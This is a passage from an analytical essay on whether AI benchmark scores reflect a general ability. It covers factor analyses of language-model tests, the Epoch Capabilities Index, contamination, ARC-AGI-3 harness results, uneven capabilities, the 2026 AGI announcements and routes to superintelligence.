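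Loadings of 0.96 for classics, 0.88 for French and 0.65 for music give correlations of 0.84 between classics and French, 0.62 between classics and music, and 0.57 between French and music. Three loadings can match almost any three correlations, so this alone proves little. But Spearman had six measures for each boy, and six loadings reproduce all 15 correlations between the measures to within about 0.06.

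Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variation in its scores that the factor accounts for, and averaging the squares gives the share for the whole set of tests. This average is about 63% for Spearman's six measures. It is usually 40% to 50% for modern sets of human tests, according to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023).

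A strong general factor among language models would mean only that the models that beat others on one test tend to beat them on the rest. It would not measure how capable the models are in absolute terms, because researchers express every score relative to the group's average before they calculate the factor. They have found general factors in dogs and mice as well.

### One ability or many overlapping skills

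In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) distinguishes the statistical pattern, which is well established in people, from the claim that a single mental capacity produces it. The general factor might summarize test scores the way a price index summarizes much of the movement in thousands of prices, without causing any of it.

In 1916 another British psychologist, Godfrey Thomson, showed how the pattern could arise without a general ability. Suppose that people have 1,000 small skills that vary independently, and that each test score is the sum of 500 of them, picked at random. Any two tests will share about 250 skills, so the correlation between their scores will be about

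$$\frac{250}{500} = 0.5.$$

Every loading is then $\sqrt{0.5}\approx 0.71$, so a general factor accounts for 50% of the variation, much as it does in people, even though none of the 1,000 skills is general.

The two explanations lead to different forecasts when a developer improves a model at one kind of task. If training for a programming test raised one ability behind every test, scores would rise on all of them. In Thomson's account, a developer who improved 100 of the 500 skills behind the programming test would improve about 50 of the skills behind a typical medical test, and none of those behind a test that shared no skills with programming. But if the developer trains the next model on more of everything, all the scores rise on either account, so their rising together doesn't show which account is right.

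### What the scores of language models have in common

For a long time there were too few capable language models for this kind of analysis. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), by Burnell and colleagues, was the first to apply it to language models. They had only 29 models and found three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The factors correlated with one another. The statistical fit was poor, as they had expected from such a small sample.

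Later studies with more models found one dominant factor. Ilić and Gignac analyzed 591 models, the number left after they removed near-duplicates from 3,862 on a public leaderboard. Scores on the 12 tests all correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. The general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores. They had also expected four separate abilities but found only one smaller factor, for knowledge and reading. They called the general factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning expertise acquired in training.

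The choice of tests probably made the factor look stronger. Nine of the 12 came from the same multiple-choice exam, Massive Multitask Language Understanding, and none measured visual ability, short-term memory or speed. The models also weren't fully independent of one another. Ilić and Gignac narrowed the set to 591 by comparing the models' names and parameter counts, but this can miss that two models with different names were adapted from the same original.

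Their table of correlations also raises a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Kearns (2025) explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that two mathematics tests should correlate more strongly with each other than with a geography quiz. Otherwise we can't tell mathematical ability from being good at tests in general. In Ilić and Gignac's data, scores on school arithmetic problems correlated at 0.62 with another test of elementary mathematics and at 0.75 with a test of health knowledge. Chance affected the other mathematics test more because it had only 51 questions, but that explains only part of the difference.

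In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh analysed 156 newer models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation in scores. They took this partly as a sign that the benchmarks are redundant, and adapted three tests from clinical psychology to look for what they miss.

In one of these tests, the model has to find tokens hidden in boxes without reopening boxes it has already ruled out. It was given a full history of its moves, so it didn't have to remember them. GPT-5 scored 0.63 when it saw the boxes only as an image and 0.99 when it also got the same information as text. People's scores did not differ significantly between text and images. Only two of the ten models tested had difficulty with the same versions of the tests as people did. Average scores on the three clinical tests still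 had a correlation of 0.86 with average scores on standard benchmarks, but the correlation for a visual pattern puzzle on its own was only 0.09. Ten models are too few to measure such correlations precisely, but GPT-5's results show that a model can do well on most benchmarks and still have a weakness we wouldn't expect in a person with similar scores.

### When every skill improves with each release

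Psychologists usually compare people tested at about the same time, whereas studies of language models often mix releases from several years. Suppose a developer releases five models and trains each one separately in law, image recognition and programming. All three skills improve by ten points per release on average. The figures in brackets show how far each score lies above or below this trend.

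| Model | Law | Image recognition | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 (+4) | 27 (−3) | 31 (+1) |
| 2 | 38 (−2) | 46 (+6) | 36 (−4) |
| 3 | 46 (−4) | 50 (0) | 56 (+6) |
| 4 | 58 (−2) | 54 (−6) | 56 (−4) |
| 5 | 74 (+4) | 73 (+3) | 71 (+1) |

The three columns of scores all correlate with one another at 0.92 to 0.95. But the correlations between the figures in brackets are exactly zero, so a model that is unusually good at law for its release date is no more likely to be unusually good at programming. A researcher who looked only at the scores would find a very strong general factor, even though the developer had to improve each skill separately.

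Krakauer checked for this in 19 models released from 2023 onwards that had scores on five benchmarks. He used principal component analysis, a method similar to factor analysis that finds the weighted sum of scores with the most variation. The first component accounted for 90% of the variation. He then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only the deviations from it. The deviations still correlated positively for every pair of benchmarks, with an average correlation of 0.71, and the first component still accounted for 77% of the variation.

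So most of the pattern survives when we allow for release dates, unlike in the five-model example. The 77% isn't directly comparable with Ilić and Gignac's 66%, however, because a principal component also picks up variation that belongs to a single test. With $k$ tests that all have the same correlation $r$ with one another, its share is

$$\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k},$$

which for five tests and $r=0.71$ gives 77%, while a general factor would account for 71%. A straight line also removes only steady growth. If several developers made the same sudden advance at about the same time, it would still show up as a correlation.

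Krakauer bases the fall in the paper's title on a comparison of two periods. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer suggests that developers were scaling up similar models in the first period and later began to specialise, particularly in long reasoning. But both samples are small, with eight models in the first period and only four in the second.

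With so few models, even unrelated tests produce a large first component by chance. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of seven models on the same four benchmarks to remove any real relation between the tests, the first component still reached 64% about one time in twenty. It would reach 64% more often with four models. When he shuffled the scores of eight models, the first component rarely exceeded 61%, so the earlier 92% indicates a real pattern, but we can't tell from the later figure whether that pattern had weakened. Krakauer says the sample is too small to confirm a second factor.

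He puts more weight on a fall from 92% to 77% between two neighbouring periods, measured on five benchmarks with seven models in each period. Specialisation may explain the fall, but the tests may also have become easier for the models. The average score rose from 59% to 80%, and once most models are close to full marks, the differences between them are small and partly random, which weakens the correlations.

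He also subtracted the first component from the scores and found that 7 of the 10 remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He inferred that models gain in one ability at the expense of another, but the subtraction alone would produce such a result. The five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the component, so each model's five remaining scores must add up to about zero. Five equally variable quantities that always add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25.

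The exceptions suggest that there are narrower abilities beneath the general factor. Scores on competition mathematics still correlated with scores on graduate-level science, and scores on school arithmetic with scores on short programming problems. Psychologists find a similar hierarchy of abilities in people.

### Separating size from ability

Models released on the same day can still differ greatly in size, and larger ones tend to do better at most things. Kearns suspected that the general factor in earlier studies mainly reflected model size. He analysed 4,395 openly available models on 19 kinds of problem, from tracking shuffled objects to detecting sarcasm. The scores had an average correlation of 0.64, which fell to 0.48 after he removed the part of each score that model size could predict, so size explained only part of the correlation.

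An ordinary factor analysis of the same scores gave one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation explained by all the factors together. This is a share of the shared variation only, so it isn't comparable with the other studies' percentages. Kearns describes the factor as a proxy for size, but the logarithm of a model's parameter count explained only about 47% of the differences between models on this factor. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, size explained roughly a quarter, and the gains were steepest below about 10 billion parameters.

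To separate size from ability, Kearns built a model with two stages. The first relates size to several abilities, and the second relates these abilities to the scores. In simplified form,

$$\text{ability}_{k} = w_k \ln n + \text{other influences}, \qquad \text{score}_{i} = \sum_k L_{ik}\,\text{ability}_{k} + \text{error}_i,$$

where $n$ is the number of parameters, $w_k$ is the effect of size on ability $k$, and $L_{ik}$ is the loading of test $i$ on that ability. The error term allows for quirks of a single test, such as confusing instructions. Kearns also converted the scores so that equal gains in ability would trace an S-shaped curve, since scores can't go above 100% or, on average, fall far below the guessing level.

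The dominant factor then split into three, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. The first related most to counting and reading simple formulas, the second to sarcasm and common-sense judgements, and the third to following a situation through many steps. The three also began to improve at different model sizes.

Kearns's own comparisons suggest that the general factor split up mainly because he converted the scores with an S-shaped curve. He concludes that allowing for size reveals the general factor as an illusion, but he got almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%) when he converted the scores without putting size into the model. He also allowed the factors to correlate with one another, and if they do, there may be a more general factor above them, as in the human hierarchy.

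He then used the abilities to predict scores on a kind of problem he had left out. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 3.56 when he predicted from size alone. A model's results on other tests therefore contain information about its score on a new test that its size does not. This is some of the better evidence for abilities that extend across tasks, although all 19 kinds of problem were multiple-choice questions from one collection.

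If the general factor matched model size perfectly, that would be consistent with the scaling view, which predicts that larger models will be better at most things. It would still leave open whether size improves one shared ability or hundreds of separate skills.

### What the Epoch Capabilities Index measures

Forecasters who want a single trend line often use the Epoch Capabilities Index, published by Epoch AI. No benchmark is useful for long, since early models score close to zero on hard ones and later models get nearly everything right on easy ones. The index joins many benchmarks into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It gives each model $m$ an ability $C_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$, and chooses the values that best fit

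$$\text{score}_{mb} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(C_m-D_b)}},$$

where $a_b$ sets how sharply scores rise as ability increases. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch fixed them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

The method can compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose model A scores 20% on an exam and model B scores 80%. On a software benchmark, B scores 20% and model C scores 80%. The odds of a right answer rise from 1:4 to 4:1 each time, a factor of 16. If both tests are equally steep, C is as far above B as B is above A. The formula then implies that A would score about 1.5% on the software benchmark and C about 98.5% on the exam.

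But B's lead over A was measured on an exam, and C's lead over B on a software benchmark. The index adds the two leads together as if they were amounts of the same ability. Researchers seldom test A on the software benchmark or C on the exam, because they expect A to score too close to zero, and C too close to full marks, for the results to be useful. Comparisons across the longest periods therefore depend most on the assumption that all the tests measure one ability.

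Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the index had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Epoch's figures for September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra reached 167, show a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024. Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% time horizon. By that rule, 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every 130 days.

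A straight line on the index means that, on any given benchmark, the best model's odds of a right answer grow by the same factor every year. It doesn't show that intelligence grows by equal amounts, since Michell's objection applies to this scale too. It also doesn't show how much of the growth came from scaling, because the horizontal axis is time, not computation. Epoch can include only abilities for which someone has built a benchmark, so the line could stay straight even if models made no progress at remembering last month's work.

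In Epoch's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham found that the largest component of benchmark scores matched general capability. The second-largest separated models that were good at long tasks with tools, but relatively weak at vision and mathematics, from models with the opposite profile. He called it "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models had the first profile most clearly. The general component supports step 4, at least for the abilities that people test. The second component shows that two models with the same index score can suit quite different jobs, so a forecast of the index doesn't settle which of those jobs the next model will do well.

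### Leaked questions and training for the test

All these analyses assume that a score reflects what a model can do with questions it hasn't seen. Many benchmarks are public, so their questions and answers can end up in the training text, a problem known as contamination. Suppose two models can really solve 30% and 60% of the questions on a test, and both have memorised the answers to the same randomly chosen fifth of it. Their scores will be

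$$0.2 + 0.8\times 0.3 = 44\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.2 + 0.8\times 0.6 = 68\%.$$

The weaker model gains 14 points and the stronger one only 8, so the gap between them shrinks.

Contamination can also strengthen a general factor. A large collection of web pages may contain questions from dozens of benchmarks, and a model trained on it would score higher on all of them at once. Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) that larger models memorise more of their training text. Larger models could therefore do better on many tests partly because they remember the answers.

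The best check for contamination is to write new questions of the same kind. Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale AI did this for school arithmetic in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Several families of models did worse on the new problems than on the public ones, which suggests that they had partly memorised the public problems or very similar ones. The leading models showed little sign of this. Contamination can therefore distort a ranking, but it is unlikely to explain most of the leading models' progress, at least on tests like this one.

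Developers can also train towards a test without using its questions. They can collect thousands of similar problems, or keep whichever version of a model scores best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, the highest score would still be, on average, about two standard deviations above their true level.

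Such training affects the general factor differently from contamination. Preparing a model for one test weakens that test's correlation with the others, but preparing it for every well-known test strengthens all the correlations. A model prepared for all of them may have learned the skills behind each test, so its scores may be genuine. They are still a poor guide to a skill that nobody trained, as in the example of law, image recognition and programming.

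After IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, the psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed a stricter test. Experts on human intelligence would write a unique set of IQ tests, and at the harder of two levels, programmers could not add data or algorithms to help the system with these tests. Ilić and Gignac think modern language models meet this condition to some extent, because researchers know not to train models on the tests. But nine of the 12 tests they used came from an exam that had been public since 2020.

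## Do the gains carry over to unfamiliar tasks and ordinary work?

Step 5 is the claim that a model's general ability extends to unfamiliar tasks and ordinary work, across as wide a range as humans can handle. To check this for unfamiliar tasks, researchers need tests that developers can't prepare their models for, which is what Detterman wanted. To check it for ordinary work, they have to give models real jobs and look at the results.

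### How the ARC-AGI tests resist preparation

The three ARC-AGI tests are the best-known tests of performance on unfamiliar tasks. François Chollet published the first in 2019 alongside his definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit he co-founded, now runs all three.

An ARC-AGI-1 task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation explains in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that every task has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help. Solving the tasks requires no prior knowledge beyond basic notions such as objects and symmetry. Official scores come from tasks that the foundation keeps private. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but needs several steps of reasoning. People take about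 five minutes per task, compared with 30 seconds on ARC-AGI-1.

These defences weakened as models improved. A developer can have a model invent and solve puzzles in the same style, then check the solutions with a program and train on the successful reasoning. After training on millions of these, a model is familiar with the style of the private puzzles even though it has not seen them. The foundation believes that this has happened, whether or not developers intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt showed the grids as numbers and did not mention ARC. In its reasoning, the model nevertheless referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours those numbers stand for in ARC puzzles.

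In March 2026 the foundation therefore changed the format. ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small games, and the player gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. On each turn the player sees a grid of coloured cells and presses a key or clicks on a cell. Only 25 of the games are public, and the private ones mostly work differently. The designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions.

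In the game cd82, for example, one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint, and the player must copy a pattern shown in the top left corner. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how two models from the first half of 2026 failed. Claude Opus 4.7 had identified the rotation by its fourth move and the paint by its sixth, but never worked out that matching the pattern required rotating the container before dipping it. GPT-5.5 mistook the game for a familiar one, either a sand simulation or a colour-filling puzzle.

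The score for a level depends on how many moves the player needs:

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

where $a$ is the model's number of moves and $h$ is the median number among the people who completed the level. A model that needs twice as many moves as people gets 25%, and one that needs five times as many gets 4%. (A cap limits the credit for beating people.) A total of 63% could mean that a model finished every level with 26% more moves than people needed. It could also mean that the model matched people in 63% of the games and got nowhere in the rest.

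### From below 1% to 100%

For five years, AI systems scored below about 20% on ARC-AGI-1, according to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). Competition entries passed 50% in 2024, and the leading models now score 98.5%. On ARC-AGI-2, OpenAI's o3 scored about 3% soon after the benchmark's launch, and the winning competition entry scored 24% later in 2025. GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8% by November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. ARC-AGI-3 remained difficult for AI systems for about six months.

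| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize also lists scores above 97% for recent models from Google and Anthropic, without specifying the harness.

The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but a typical person might not. Ten people tried each game, and the designers could keep a game if at least two of them finished it. With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels, so it did better on these games than most people would. ARC Prize admits in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it had expected AI systems to keep needing many more moves than people.

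### Does the harness count?

The two harnesses differ in what the model keeps from one move to the next. Under the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses the conversation when it gets long. Both features come from OpenAI's system for managing context.

With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning switched off, compared with 62.7% under the standard harness at maximum effort. This suggests that keeping track of the game so far matters more than thinking longer about each move. The 99.9% run with the adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

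Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large increase. TNW's headline overstates the harness's role, because the adapter contains no hints about the games. But TNW also reports that Nvidia built a harness that took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. If so, poor context handling had hidden much of that model's ability, and the progress between July and September looks larger than it was.

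Whether a harness belongs to the system we are judging depends on what it contributes. Before the launch, researchers at Duke University built one while working with three public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game but stayed at 0% on a third kind of game. The harness's designers deserve much of the credit for the 97.1%. The Provider Adapter, by contrast, works unchanged on games that nobody at OpenAI has seen, and any developer can use the same features for other work. So it makes sense to count the adapter as part of the system, much as we count a person's memory of the last few moves.

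ARC Prize originally planned to publish official scores without any harness because, it argued, a future AGI would not need "task-specific external handholding". The adapter isn't task-specific, and ARC Prize now reports both scores. The foundation had also predicted that companies would build good harness ideas into their products. For instance, outside researchers had GPT-3 write out intermediate reasoning, and this technique later became part of OpenAI's o1.

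Someone who wants to know what a larger network will add should still use the standard scores, because they hold the harness fixed. Extrapolating from 7.8% in one harness to 99.9% in another mixes the effect of the network with the effect of the harness. An employer deciding whether to use Astra should look at its performance in the best general-purpose harness available.

### General ability or targeted training?

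The private games have their own rules, so Astra must have learned something that applies beyond the games it had practised. ARC Prize noticed that Astra invented a compact notation for a game's objects and controls and used it to plan several moves ahead.

But OpenAI could have trained it on thousands of invented games. Games are well suited to reinforcement learning because a program can check whether the player has won. ARC Prize doesn't examine this possibility in its analysis of Astra, although it suspects something similar happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. The result would still have some value after such training, since someone who has played a hundred puzzle games and quickly masters another has learned something general about puzzle games. But we would have less reason to expect the same model to cope with an unfamiliar legal dispute.

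Other models' results give more reason for caution. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November 2026, scores 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. In July, GPT-5.6 scored 97.5%, 92.5% and 7.8% on the same three tests. ARC-AGI-3's scoring rule exaggerates these gaps because it gives little credit for slow solutions. Even so, these models should have done much better on the ARC-AGI-3 games if their high scores on the earlier grid puzzles had reflected a general ability to deal with novelty.

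Scores from a test's first weeks are the most informative, because nobody has had time to prepare. Those early scores were low, at about 3% on ARC-AGI-2 and 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3, but the models tested were much weaker than Astra. In September ARC Prize was still deciding what its next test should measure, so nobody could yet say how Astra would do on an ARC test that was new to everyone. A high score in the first week of such a test would be far better evidence for step 5 than 100% on ARC-AGI-3 is now.

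Researchers can also learn more from the existing tests. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026), which treats these tests as diagnostic tools rather than definitions of reasoning, proposes varying a task in controlled ways to see whether a model can apply the same abstract idea to each version. It also proposes checking whether the model revises its beliefs when a game contradicts them.

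### Mathematics beyond the textbook

Mathematics provides the strongest evidence of breadth outside games. Epoch AI published FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5% of them. OpenAI reports 98% for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch had corrected the test by then, because 42% of all FrontierMath problems contained errors. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), Astra then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch declared the test saturated.

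A FrontierMath problem has an answer that its author already knows. Open problems are a better test, since no training text can contain the solution. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) mentions that Astra helped improve a result about the gaps between prime numbers. In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They include claimed results about the Riemann zeta function and a special case of the Hodge conjecture, both central to famous unsolved problems.

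Some of these results are more trustworthy than others. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript, but the proof is unlikely to contain a mistake. OpenAI warns that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, so mathematicians still need to check them.

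Even if we accept only the checked results, it is very hard to argue that models merely recombine answers from their training text. But we can't infer much from those results about work in general, because a program can't check the results of most jobs.

### Research and software in practice

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues studied work with both checkable and uncheckable parts. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering, and the papers' original authors judged the two results and rejected both. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the cases with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

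Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, and researchers may be harsh judges of someone else's work on their own question. NeurIPS rejects most submissions, and both models are older than GPT-6 Astra. But METR found a similar result in November when it asked models to design tests. In both studies, the models built things well but were much worse at deciding what was worth building.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang compared AI's effect on coding activity with its effect on the software that reached users, in a study described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Coding activity rose by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, and there was no corresponding rise in downloads.

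A gap like this can appear even if the AI writes excellent code. An increase of 180% means 2.8 times as much activity. Suppose that coding makes up 36% of the work behind a release, and that AI makes it 2.8 times as fast but speeds up nothing else. The time per release falls to

$$0.64 + \frac{0.36}{2.8} \approx 0.77$$

of what it was, so the same team can produce $1/0.77 \approx 1.3$ times as many releases. The rest of its time goes on things like deciding what to build, testing it and getting colleagues to approve it. The 36% is invented, and the study's figures would also fit a situation in which much of the extra code was useless. Downloads are an especially demanding measure, because people have limited time for new software however good it is.

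This result suggests that higher test scores may not produce proportionate economic effects. Under these assumptions, a model that became ten times as good at coding would increase releases by less than half. For larger gains, it would have to take over the other parts of the job, for which test scores provide the least evidence.

### Uneven ability and scale

A model can solve problems most experts can't and then fail at something an ordinary employee finds easy, an unevenness people in the field call "jaggedness." Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports some of Astra's scores on tests closer to ordinary work. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which involves operating a computer, 59.3% on the professional tasks of Agents' Last Exam, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a process with many steps.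 All three scores are far below its 98% on research mathematics.

To measure jaggedness, we would need to compare the model with skilled people on each kind of task and see how much its relative standing varies. Comparing the model's percentages with each other isn't enough, because skilled people might also score 98% on one test and 41% on another.

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper explains this pattern by arguing that reasoning models do well wherever the underlying network has enough knowledge of a field and a program can check the answers. It describes the word "jagged" as misleading, because the models' strengths and weaknesses follow from what developers trained them for. This explanation fits the strong results in mathematics and programming and the weak ones in choosing research directions, as well as Astra's later success at the games, where winning is easy to check.

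Reports on GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, many of them collected by Zvi Mowshowitz, suggest that scaling doesn't always narrow the gaps. One user said the model had finished a mathematics project that they had spent two months on with another model, and several others praised it on very hard problems. But at Every, a company of 30 people that tests new models on its own work, nobody who tried it switched to it. Testers there called it a step back for writing and found that it stopped too soon on large programming jobs. Sam Altman conceded that OpenAI had more to do to make the models "nice to work with".

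Such reports come from people who chose to post them, and their work and habits differ. Standard tests depend less on individual users, but their results are just as mixed. Artificial Analysis compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor in September, and TNW summarises the results. The new model made up answers much less often when it didn't know something, and it was better at long pieces of knowledge work. But it did worse on a set of tasks weighted by economic value, and on banking support, scientific programming and reasoning about long documents. GPT-5 also doubled GPT-4's total score on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, but it was no better at storing long-term memories.

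Models could become able to do whole jobs even if their abilities stay just as uneven. Suppose a model's ability follows a bell curve across kinds of task, with an average one standard deviation above the level a job requires. The model is good enough for about 84% of kinds of task. If the job involves 20 unrelated kinds, the chance that the model is good enough for all of them is $0.84^{20}\approx 0.03$. If its ability at every kind of task rises by one more standard deviation, with the spread unchanged, it is good enough for 97.7% of kinds, and the chance for all 20 rises to $0.977^{20}\approx 0.63$.

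This is the best argument for expecting scale to deal with jaggedness, and it would also make progress in whole jobs look sudden. But it assumes that all abilities improve together. If training doesn't improve one necessary ability, as happened with memory storage between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the model still won't be able to do the job, even if all the others improve. Developers then have to fix that ability separately or find a harness that makes up for the weakness.

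### The announcements of September 2026

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." Fried reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". OpenAI did not formally claim in its launch materials that it had reached AGI.

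A few days later Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips, and 400,000 more were on the way. Huang had already declared AGI achieved in March, when the best model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, so Astra's results can't be what convinced him. That time he cited the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

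OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was more reserved. He wrote in a blog post that AI can only "simulate facets of human behaviour", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*.

Few disputed the main test result. In OpenAI's launch post, Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, says that Astra effectively reached "human parity on the benchmark". The foundation said the same day that it was not claiming Astra was AGI, because the games are small, closed worlds with fixed rules and goals. Its co-founder Mike Knoop added that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

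OpenAI's handling of the scores caused some argument. Fortune (2026) found that the company had changed several figures after publication. It lowered the mathematics test score it reported for a rival, Claude Fable 5.1, from 87.8% to 78%, then raised it to 83%. Astra's own ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 98.6% in a draft for journalists to 99.99% in the published post. ARC Prize's table gives 98.6% for Astra's maximum effort setting and 99.9% for its "high" setting, so OpenAI may simply have switched to the setting with the better score. All six settings scored above 96% with the adapter, so the choice hardly affects conclusions about Astra. The temporary changes to rivals' scores matter more, since they briefly made Astra's lead in mathematics look larger.

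Other replies concerned the meaning of AGI. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney told Information Age that no definition was stable enough to judge Astra against (*OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026). She asked why economic value should set the threshold, as it does in OpenAI's charter, and which humans a system has to be smarter than, and further test results could not answer those questions. Altman partly agrees and recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". Gary Marcus wanted both a clear definition and convincing evidence that Astra meets it, according to UNIAN's *Глава Nvidia заявив, що людство увійшло в епоху AGI* ("Nvidia's head says humanity has entered the AGI era").

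Once someone chooses a definition, much of the dispute becomes factual. Under the charter's definition, an AGI must outperform people at most paid work, and Astra's scores of 41% to 73% on work-like tests don't show that it does. Under ARC Prize's definition, an AGI can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. Astra has met that standard for a set of short games, but it would need testing on many other kinds of skill. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig set a lower standard, which the chatbots of 2023 already met, so in their view nothing fundamental happened in September.

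Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, made a prediction that is easier to check. He was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

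## Would growth continue from general intelligence to superintelligence?

Step 6 is the claim that growth continues past human level to superintelligence. Reaching human level doesn't guarantee this, because the methods that got a system there may not take it much further. But there is also no obvious reason for growth to stop at human level.

Chess and Go programs kept improving after they beat the world's best players. A human brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about as much power as a light bulb, and a data centre has neither limit. *From AGI to ASI* lists further advantages of digital systems that grow with more computation. Such systems can take in several books in seconds, run faster on better chips, and pool what many copies have learned. The paper concludes that AI is unlikely to plateau at or near human level, at least if we count what groups of AI systems can do together.

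A single system might still stall at general intelligence. One possible cause is what the paper calls the "abstraction barrier", the possibility that models trained on human writing can't form new concepts, which is also the worry behind Hassabis's Einstein test. A model with this limit could think much faster than a physicist but never find an idea that physicists didn't already have.

Proofs that some problems are intractable are weak evidence of where a ceiling on AI capability might be. In an older essay that Gwern discusses, Ramez Naam doubted that a sudden leap to superintelligence was near, partly because problems like protein folding are so hard to compute. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 later predicted the shapes of many proteins accurately without solving the general problem exactly. Similarly, chess programs can beat every human player, even though no foreseeable computer could play perfectly.

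### Four routes and their frictions

*From AGI to ASI* requires a superintelligence to reliably outperform, in virtually all fields, tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. It should also need no more than about a tenth of the time. The paper's AGI only has to match the median person on most cognitive tasks, so a system as good as a human expert at everything would fall between the two. The paper describes four routes from AGI to superintelligence.

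| Route | How it might work | Main frictions |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Developers keep increasing computation, model size and data | Money, chips, energy or suitable data run short; today's training methods reach their limit; nobody can measure general ability well above human level |
| New paradigms | Researchers find methods that need less data, energy or computation | Ideas get harder to find; a new method may show its value only at a scale that is expensive to reach |
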